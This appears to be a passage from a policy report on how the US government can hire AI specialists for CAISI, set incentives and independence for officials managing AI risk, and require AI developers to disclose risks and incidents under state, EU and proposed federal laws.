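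The administration has asked for much less. NIST's budget request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million in fiscal year 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million. NIST expects the extra money to double the number of test reports CAISI publishes in 2027, from four to eight. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

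The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology work by $20 million and its quantum research by $30 million. If Congress paid for CAISI with these cuts, the country would lose whatever that work would have produced. New money would be better, and the sums are small enough that Congress could easily find it.

In June the House science committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law, with $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both amendments because, he said, nobody yet knew the right numbers.

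Money can only help so quickly. To reach 184 people, CAISI would have to grow at least sixfold. If it did so in a year, most of its staff would be new, and the few experienced ones would spend much of their time interviewing candidates and training new hires.

### Ways to hire specialists

**Direct-hire authority** lets an agency offer a job to a qualified applicant without the usual ranking of candidates. Agencies can use it when they face a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028, and CAISI's parent agency already uses it for some posts. Direct hire saves time but doesn't change pay, so it is most useful for hiring people who already want the job.

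**Special pay** includes bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. The larger bonus would bring the pay for one of CAISI's planned $169,279 posts to just over the $250,600 limit, so the specialist would receive $250,600. OPM can exceed the limit for a few "critical" positions. The Pentagon can hire a small number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal rules on hiring and pay, and Mahmood wants to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms.

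Financial regulators have a broader exemption. In 1989, Congress let several of them set their own pay so that they could compete with banks for staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) got this power only in 2002, after about a third of its staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover then fell, although the end of the dot-com boom had also made private jobs less attractive. Congress could give CAISI the same power, which would be simpler than asking OPM for one exception after another. The SEC's experience suggests that this is worth doing before staff leave.

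**Secondments** bring people into government for a fixed term while they keep their old jobs. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend someone to an agency and keep paying part of their salary. The act doesn't cover companies, where most AI specialists work, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to change that. The Pentagon already has a separate exchange scheme for company staff. A secondee from an AI company should not test that company's models, which limits what they can do at CAISI.

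**Fellowships** are the main new federal effort. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, with cohorts of 1,000 fellows who spend one or two years in technical jobs at federal agencies. OPM recruits the fellows centrally, and agencies pay their salaries. Mahmood reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, or more than 35 for each place in a cohort, so plenty of technical people will at least consider government work. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the figure doesn't show how many applicants understand frontier AI, accepted an offer or did useful work.

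Mahmood suggests that Congress spend $50 million to pay a third of each fellow's salary, and create a part-time reserve whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Winter and Bullock propose a similar reserve of experts for emergencies. It would be cheap, but the reservists would need clearances and some practice before an emergency.

Congress needs expertise too. Irwin (2026) found in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that no House member appeared to have a personal aide who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such aide, as a fellow.

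**Contracts with outside evaluators** avoid the federal pay scale. An agency can pay a specialist organisation such as METR to test a model, and the organisation sets its own salaries. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes doing this on a larger scale, through a research centre that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside body would run. The United States has used such centres for nuclear weapons and space research for decades. The government would still need its own experts to choose contractors and notice poor work.

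**Officials working inside AI companies** would see much more than those who wait for reports. The Institute for Progress wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place staff at the frontier developers, where they could follow major research projects and watch how each company handles risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The placements would also keep officials' skills current, but close contact could make them too sympathetic to the company or keen to work there.

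### Does higher pay attract better officials?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Mexico. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a government programme that was hiring about 350 community development agents for poor municipalities. The programme advertised the job at 106 recruitment sites. Some sites, chosen at random, offered 5,000 pesos a month, and the rest offered 3,750. Every applicant took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation.

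The higher salary attracted people who scored better on the intelligence tests, had earned more in their previous jobs, and were at least as interested in public service as the other applicants. It also raised the share of people who accepted a job offer by about 15 percentage points. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2%.

However, higher pay may also deter some of the most motivated applicants. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno varied what applicants in Uganda heard about the likely earnings from a new job as a community health promoter. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged those who cared most about helping others. Because the job was new, people seem to have taken the pay as a sign of what kind of work it was. The people CAISI wants to hire know its mission much better,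 so this effect would probably be weaker there.

The Mexican result gives good reason to expect that higher pay would improve the pool of applicants, but we can't use it to predict by how much. Raising pay from $195,200 to $250,600 is a 28% increase, close to the experiment's 33%. If American AI specialists responded as the Mexican applicants did, the number of willing recruits would rise by about 60%. But both Mexican salaries were competitive with what the applicants could earn elsewhere, while $250,600 is only half the industry median. Many specialists would turn down either American salary. A raise would persuade those already close to accepting, perhaps because they care about the work or are tired of their company.

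The experiment also measured who applied and accepted, not how well they later did the job.

### What 100 specialists would cost

Suppose a government hires 100 specialists at $300,000 each, about 54% above the top of the General Schedule. IFP estimates that a specialist paid $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other overheads.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 100 specialists at $195,200, with overheads | $35 million |
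| Extra salary of $104,800 each | $10.5 million |
| Total if overheads stay the same | $45.5 million |
| Total if overheads rise in line with salaries | $54 million |

The total is 5–6% of the $854 million that NIST requested for 2027. The premium alone is just over 1% of that request, but it is slightly more than CAISI's entire appropriation for 2026. Without a larger budget, CAISI would have to employ fewer people to pay them more, so permission to raise pay would do little for it.

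If AI proves benign, the government would lose at most the $54 million a year, and probably much less. The same specialists could check foreign models for hidden flaws and help agencies use AI safely and avoid buying products that don't work. Saving 5% on $1 billion of AI purchases would cover nearly the whole cost. The government could also let fixed-term contracts expire if it no longer needed the staff. This makes hiring specialists one of the clearer low-regret measures, at least up to a few hundred people.

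### Objections

If the government doesn't pay AI specialists $300,000, it may be left with an empty post or someone who can't do the work. Most of these specialists would take a large pay cut even at that salary. Some taxpayers will still dislike paying that much to people who are already rich. That is a reason not to pay the premium to everyone with "AI" in their job title, so agencies should test technical skill before they offer it.

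Resentment among other staff is a more serious problem. In a study published in 2012, David Card and colleagues told some employees of the University of California about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their department and job type became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. Paying a premium to 100 people could therefore make it harder to keep the lawyers, biologists and managers who work with them. UK AISI pays a technical allowance on top of a civil-service salary, which at least makes the reason for the difference clear. A separate organisation with its own pay scale would avoid some of the comparisons.

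Government hiring could also take people away from safety research. If CAISI hired ten testers from METR to run the same tests they were already running, the public would gain very little. It would gain more if those testers could use classified information about biological weapons, or if ministers and generals listened to them for the first time. Agencies can limit the loss by recruiting engineers who work on ordinary AI products, a much larger group, and by paying outside evaluators instead of hiring their staff.

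Many recruits will leave within two years. Suppose a specialist needs six months to become useful. Someone who stays for two years is then useful for 75% of that time, compared with 88% for someone who stays for four. This loss is real but tolerable, particularly because knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date so quickly that regular newcomers are an advantage. High turnover does more damage if managers leave too, because nobody remembers why a test was designed in a certain way or which company's assurances proved false. Short terms therefore work best alongside a core of permanent staff. Where people work after leaving government raises separate problems of loyalty and incentives.

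CAISI does not have that stable core now. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News found critics who feared political interference with the centre's findings, and others who thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results, which makes the job less attractive to researchers. Mahmood argues that putting CAISI into law would protect it from political turnover. That would cost almost nothing, and it would give specialists considering a 70% pay cut more reason to believe the job will still exist in a year.

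## What incentives should officials who manage AI risk have?

Governments should pay officials who manage AI risk a fixed salary and judge them on work that other people can check, such as their forecasts and performance in exercises. A bonus for avoiding catastrophe would do little, because catastrophes are so rare that even careless officials will usually get through a term without one. Hardly anyone has studied these officials' incentives, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as disaster relief, medicine, aviation and banking.

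### Do voters reward prevention?

When an official prevents a catastrophe, the public can see what the precautions cost but not the harm they prevented. Elected politicians therefore have a reason to spend too little on prevention, and they set the priorities of the officials below them.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) looked for this bias in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It matched votes to federal disaster spending in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, separating relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. It also allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

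When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness was nevertheless an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. Including later years, they estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% annual discount rate and defences that lost 6% of their value each year. These are average returns, so the next dollar would have achieved less if the government had already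 funded the most urgent projects.

Payments to individuals won votes, but disaster relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have been responding more to receiving money than to relief in general. This is discouraging for AI policy, since precautions against AI risk almost never pay individuals.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Respondents also rated how likely they would be to re-elect a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. In general elections, voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster prevention referendums that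 state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of the referendums legislatures put forward on any subject.

Both results could be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey told people what the governor had done, whereas in real life the news covers relief but rarely flood defences. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. Politicians could therefore get more credit for AI precautions by publicising them. But people have lived through floods and a pandemic, and they may be less willing to pay for protection against a kind of disaster that has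 never happened.

### Regulators who forbid too much

Regulators often face the opposite pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. If it approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can name the victims, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if it hadn't delayed a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard". An agency that is blamed for harmful approvals but not for harmful delays will tend to be too cautious.

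The FDA's record is more mixed than this argument implies. It normally accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighed the harm from approving bad drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones, using data on the severity of each disease. The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, but only 1.2% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The problem seems to be a fixed rule that ignores what is at stake, more than general timidity.

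In the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering how this caution harmed the country. Only two of the reactors that the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Regulation was only part of the reason, since high construction costs and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged new plants.

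A 2024 law had already directed the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's order went further and cut the commission's safety advisory committee to the legal minimum. So a regulator that ignores lost benefits may eventually provoke a reaction that also removes useful safeguards. An official who can delay an AI model should have to record the benefits lost through the delay as well as the harm it might prevent. Later reviewers should be equally free to criticise pointless delays and reckless approvals.

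### Why a bonus for avoiding catastrophe fails

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year under an ordinary official and 0.5% under an excellent one. The chance of a five-year term without a catastrophe is then 95.1% (0.99^5) under the ordinary official and 97.5% under the excellent one.

A government that starts out thinking an official is equally likely to be ordinary or excellent would learn almost nothing from a safe term:

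| Years without a catastrophe | Chance under an ordinary official | Chance under an excellent official | Updated chance that the official is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

Even a century of safety under one official would be fairly weak evidence of good work. If the government paid $100,000 for each safe term, the ordinary official could expect about $95,100 and would gain only about $2,400 more by halving the risk, so nearly all of the money would be a reward for luck.

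Severe punishment after a catastrophe would fall on many officials who had done their jobs well. It would also give officials a strong reason to hide early signs of trouble.

The government could instead pay for things it can count, such as published test reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this often backfires. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some tasks better than others. With one measure of performance, the combined gain to both sides is

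B − C − ½*r*α²σ²

where B is the value of the work, C is what the effort costs the employee, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, α is the size of the bonus per unit of measured performance, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. A larger bonus also changes B, because the employee moves effort towards whatever the employer measures. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the best bonus is zero and the employer should pay a fixed wage.

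If CAISI paid its staff for each test report, it would probably publish more reports, but many would cover easy questions. Staff would have less time to look for dangers nobody had thought to test for. That work is much harder to count and may be more important.

Bonuses can work well for jobs with clear results. They have improved teaching, health care and tax collection in several developing countries, but there are very few good studies of bonuses for officials who make policy. Rasul and Rogger (2013) found that Nigerian civil service organisations with more performance-related management completed public projects less well, perhaps partly because complex work has many goals. The International Growth Centre's *Managing bureaucrats*, a summary of the same research, adds that giving officials more autonomy did not make services worse, despite widespread corruption. These are correlations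 from one country, but they fit the theory. Governments also often fail to carry out the bonus schemes they announce, according to the International Growth Centre's *Do civil service performance incentives work*.

### Judging work that others can check

A government that pays officials a fixed salary still has to decide whom to promote, praise or replace. Because catastrophes are rare, it needs to base those decisions on evidence that arrives more often.

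A government could name one official who is responsible for each major risk, such as the theft of model weights. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports giving each task to a single person, and Britain already assigns each risk on its national register to a government department. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain also required banks to name a senior manager for each important area. Most banks later told the regulator that this had improved behaviour, although they had an interest in saying so. A named official might define the risk so narrowly that other people were responsible for most of it. Ministers could also abuse the system by naming a junior official with no budget, who would then take the blame. Naming an official therefore helps only if that person can spend money and give orders.

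Forecasts provide faster feedback. Officials could regularly estimate the probability of specific events, such as a model passing a certain hacking test by June. The standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

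Forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015 provide decent evidence that forecasting skill can be measured and taught. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that a short training course made people more accurate, and that the best forecasters in one year were usually still among the best in the next. Most questions were about events within a year or so, and accuracy on those may not carry over to unprecedented disasters.

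Scoring officials' forecasts of a catastrophe would be useless for the same reason as the bonus. If the true yearly risk is 1%, an official who forecasts 1% can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who forecasts 0% can expect 0.0100 (lower is better). Forecasting questions should instead cover more common events that show whether an official understands the technology. Someone else should write the questions, because officials could cheat by choosing easy ones or forecasting things they control. A prize for the best forecaster would encourage reckless guesses, because cautious forecasters rarely come first.

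Real emergencies are rare, but governments can test how people respond by running unannounced exercises many times a year. Suppose an ordinary team would catch half of the simulated attacks and an excellent team three-quarters. Over 20 tests, the excellent team would catch 15 on average, while an ordinary team would have only about a 2% chance of catching at least that many. The results would be much better evidence of a team's skill than a five-year term without a disaster.

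US airport security shows both the value and the limits of such tests. In 2015, undercover testers got fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government quickly reassigned the agency's acting head. Two years later, screeners were reportedly still failing around 80% of the time, so exposing a weakness doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Officials may also learn of a test in advance, as airport security officials did from an email in 2006. Outsiders should therefore run the exercises and keep the dates secret.

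### Near misses and bad news

A near miss can reveal bad work before it does serious harm, but people tend to treat it as a success. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

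Independent reviewers can correct for this by judging the decision on what the official knew at the time. The US government's hurried response to Claude Mythos would be a good case to review. Reviewers could find out which officials had received warnings about such models and what those officials did next.

Aviation is a good model for getting people to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report errors to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer over the same period, although better aircraft and training explain much of that. An agency could defeat a similar scheme for AI by classifying its near misses as routine, so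 reviewers would need access to the original records.

Officials also need protection when they raise an alarm about their own agency. US law forbids retaliation against most federal employees who report a serious danger to public safety, and those who face retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But the board had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, and court rulings have also let the president dismiss its members, the ABA Journal reported. An official deciding whether to contradict the White House might reasonably doubt that the board would help.

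Some people will raise weak alarms to protect themselves from dismissal. The law can limit this by forbidding punishment for the alarm itself while still letting managers act on poor work they documented before it. Agencies should expect a fair number of honest false alarms. If they punish every one, staff will report a danger only when they are nearly certain, and by then it may be too late.

Politicians should also have to explain in writing why they overrule safety advice. In Britain, a department's most senior civil servant can object that a spending decision is improper, unworkable or poor value for money. The minister can then proceed only by issuing a written direction, which the government normally publishes. In 2015, ministers used one to give £3 million to the charity Kids Company, which closed within weeks. The direction did not stop the payment, but it made clear that ministers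 were responsible for it.

The obvious ways around this rule are to ask for advice by telephone and to promote civil servants who never object. Some AI advice will also be too sensitive to publish. A committee of legislators could read it in private, and it could be published in full after a set number of years.

Deferred rewards would give officials a reason to care about what happens after they leave. Since the financial crisis, regulators in Britain and the EU have made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, so that the bank can cancel that part if losses emerge. A government could similarly hold back part of officials' pay for five years, then have an independent panel review their decisions before releasing it. The panel would have to judge the quality of the decisions, because even after five years the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that they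 were good.

Deferred pay is probably the weakest of these ideas. The effects of a bad decision about AI might take longer to appear than those of a bad loan, which usually show up within a few years. A new government could also withhold the money from its predecessor's staff. Specialists already take a large pay cut to work in government, and many would value an uncertain payment at much less than it cost the taxpayer. Public recognition after a good review would be cheaper and harder to object to.

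### Shares and later jobs

An official who owns shares in an AI company can profit from a bad decision long before anyone notices the harm. If a decision raised the share price by 5%, an official with $1 million in shares would gain $50,000, about a quarter of the highest salary on the main US federal pay scale. Even the appearance of a conflict can do harm, because voters are less willing to fund disaster prevention when they think policymakers benefit from it, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*.

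US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, with an exception for small holdings. Officials who own shares in an affected company can withdraw from the matter or sell the shares. Withdrawing is hardly practical for someone whose job is to test all the leading models, so most AI specialists would have to sell. The government can let them postpone the tax on their gains, which reduces the cost of selling. This doesn't help recruits who forfeit shares their company had promised but not yet given them.

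Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that employers should restrict outside work most tightly when performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a strong reason to keep selling, but an official on a fixed wage has no comparable reason to turn down paid outside work. This is a good argument for banning AI officials from consulting for AI companies, and the ban would burden most of them very little.

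Later jobs are more difficult. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. But the official might instead be tough and thorough, to show off skills that the company will want to buy. Studies of financial regulators have found evidence of both:

- Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva studied the officials who oversee insurance companies in American states. More than a third later worked in the industry, and those who did had been more lenient in office, for example by carrying out fewer financial examinations.
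- Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the SEC. Those who left for law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.
- Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used a schedule under which federal and state regulators take turns examining the same banks. State regulators were more lenient, apparently because they worried about the local economy and had fewer resources. The prospect of jobs in banking did not explain the difference.

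The prospect of a later job in industry probably distorts some officials' decisions but doesn't usually corrupt whole agencies. AI regulation may be more vulnerable than bank regulation because there are only a few leading AI developers. A bank examiner has thousands of possible employers, while an AI specialist who offends three companies may have ruled out most of the best-paid jobs in the field.

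Cooling-off periods, which delay a move into industry, reduce the temptation but also deter recruits. Suppose a specialist gives up $250,000 a year to work for the government for two years. If a ban on AI jobs for the following year costs another $500,000, the sacrifice doubles to $1 million. The government could pay the specialist's salary during the ban, but that would raise the cost of a two-year appointment by half.

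A narrower rule could stop former officials from lobbying their old agency, and from joining a company soon after making an important decision about it. Federal law already restricts such lobbying. The rule should depend on the official's duties rather than salary. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that some federal employees kept their pay just below the level that triggers a one-year restriction. At the agencies where this was most common, regulators interested in industry jobs issued fewer rules, and those rules cost companies less to follow.

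### Independence from politicians

Officials may not give honest warnings if a president can dismiss them for doing so. Congress tried to prevent this by creating commissions whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect, but that protection is now mostly gone.

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such dismissal.

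The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve from removal (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). Bomboy, in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), describes the ruling as narrow, concerning the government's failure to let a governor argue her case. A new AI agency could not easily use the Federal Reserve exception, because it depends on the central bank's long history.

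Congress therefore probably couldn't protect a commission's members from dismissal if the commission writes binding rules for AI developers. The law is less clear for other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, and that the ruling may also affect job protection for ordinary civil servants. The three dissenting justices predicted "chaos" as courts work out the answers.

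A body that only tests models and publishes the results might fall outside the ruling, since the Court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power. Congress could protect it further by placing it in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The president can't dismiss that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. Such a body could not give companies orders, but it could publish results that the White House dislikes.

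The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to agree, before an agency acts. These rules would make it harder for one party to control a commission. They could also stop it from acting in an emergency, and vacancies can prolong the problem, as when the Merit Systems Protection Board went five years without enough members for a quorum.

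The usual evidence for independence comes from central banks. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse economic growth. But this may be because countries that dislike inflation are more likely to create independent banks. The comparison with AI is also weak because anyone can check a central bank's results every month, while an independent AI regulator could fail for years without the public knowing.

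Another objection to making these officials independent is democratic. The Court argued that officials must answer to a president whom voters can hold responsible, and that "independent" agencies often become more obedient to Congress. This is a good reason to let elected leaders make the final decision on restricting AI, but a much weaker reason to let them suppress the evidence, particularly since a leader who misused AI to seize power would want to silence the officials who noticed. Independence therefore seems most valuable for testing, investigating and publishing results.

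### Making agencies count catastrophic risks

Even an honest and well-protected official may ignore a catastrophic risk if the agency's procedures leave it out. US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major new rules, following guidance from the White House budget office called Circular A-4. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no public cost-benefit analysis that tried to estimate the value of regulating dangerous AI or preventing a bioterrorist attack. Courts have sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks as zero.

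Phillips-Robins proposed three changes. A circular would tell agencies how to analyse catastrophic risks. Non-binding principles would encourage them to keep a register of such risks and not to dismiss any just because its probability fell below an arbitrary level. An executive order would require each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, with expert estimates of their probability and proposals for reducing them.

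Agencies would have to give both numbers and written reasons. Phillips-Robins argues that no risk is too uncertain to be given a probability, because officials can't avoid acting as if they had some estimate. Someone who crosses a road has in effect judged that the danger is small, and a government that does nothing about a risk has made a similar judgement. But the result of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can change completely with a small change in either number, so agencies should also explain why their conclusions are reasonable without relying on the exact figures.

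For holding officials accountable, a rough numerical estimate of risk is better than none, because a reviewer can compare "2% within five years" with later evidence but can do very little with "a serious concern". Supporters of robust decision making would object that such estimates give guesses too much authority.

The discount rate can matter as much as the probability. In 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4 to set a standard rate of 2% a year. In January 2025 Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. Preventing $1 billion of damage 50 years from now is worth about $372 million today at 2%, but only $34 million at 7%. The change makes less difference to AI risks that might arrive within a decade, since preventing $1 billion of damage in ten years is still worth about $508 million at 7%.

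Changing the circular would cost almost nothing, but the circular covers only formal rules, not decisions to leave a risk alone. The annual reports are therefore the more important part of the proposal, though they could easily become a formality. Phillips-Robins notes that an earlier executive order already requires agencies to hold yearly planning meetings, with little effect on what they do. The reports would be harder to fill with empty phrases if each had to include forecasts for the coming year and outsiders scored the previous year's forecasts.

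## What should AI developers have to tell governments?

AI developers should have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to a government within days, and regularly give it confidential reports on models they use only internally. These duties would cost the few companies they cover very little. Outside audits cost more but are probably still worth it. The case for requiring official approval before a model is released is weaker, because slow approvals could delay useful products.

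### Six ways to learn what a company knows

| Measure | Who tells whom | When | What a government could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer tells everyone how it manages risk and what its tests found | At each release, with yearly updates | Hold the company to its word and learn from outside experts' criticism |
| Confidential reporting | The developer tells an agency about risks too sensitive to publish | On a schedule, such as every three months | Notice a danger in models that no outsider can use |
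| Incident reporting | The developer tells an agency what went wrong | Within hours or days | Warn other companies and help contain the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee tells an agency what the company has not | Whenever the employee sees a danger | Investigate |
| Government testing | The developer lets officials test a model | Usually before release | Check the company's results, including against classified information |
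| Outside audit | Independent experts inspect the company and report on it | Yearly or continuously | Learn whether the company does what it says it does |

Winter and Bullock think publication and confidential reporting work best together. Academics and rival companies can find mistakes in a published document that a small agency would miss. Companies cannot safely publish how they protect their model weights, but they can tell an agency in private.

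### The laws so far

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply in some other way.

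| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
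| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

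The two American laws and the European code all require developers to write down how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The American laws make them publish the document, while the European code mostly has them send it to the AI Office, along with a detailed report on each model. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Internal use matters because a company may rely on a model for its own research long before customers see it.

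Illinois has since gone further and required yearly outside audits, the first state to do so, as Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) notes.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. That is good evidence that these laws put little burden on companies, but it also means they changed companies' behaviour less than their supporters might have hoped. They probably help most by preventing a company from quietly dropping its precautions when a rival pulls ahead.

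### The federal bills

Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give companies more duties as they grow:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened.
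- A "large" developer would also publish its safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework, and send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. A developer is large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

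Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Under the revenue test, a company that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would never count as large, so it would not have to report on internal use, however much it spent. Congress could close this gap by using the spending test alone.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, is narrower but would require developers to report some things that the FRONTIER Act would not. Developers would have seven days to report an incident, and fines could reach $2 million a day. Even before anything went wrong, developers would have to report evidence of some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to greatly speed up AI research without prompting. They would also have to report near misses in which luck alone had prevented serious harm.

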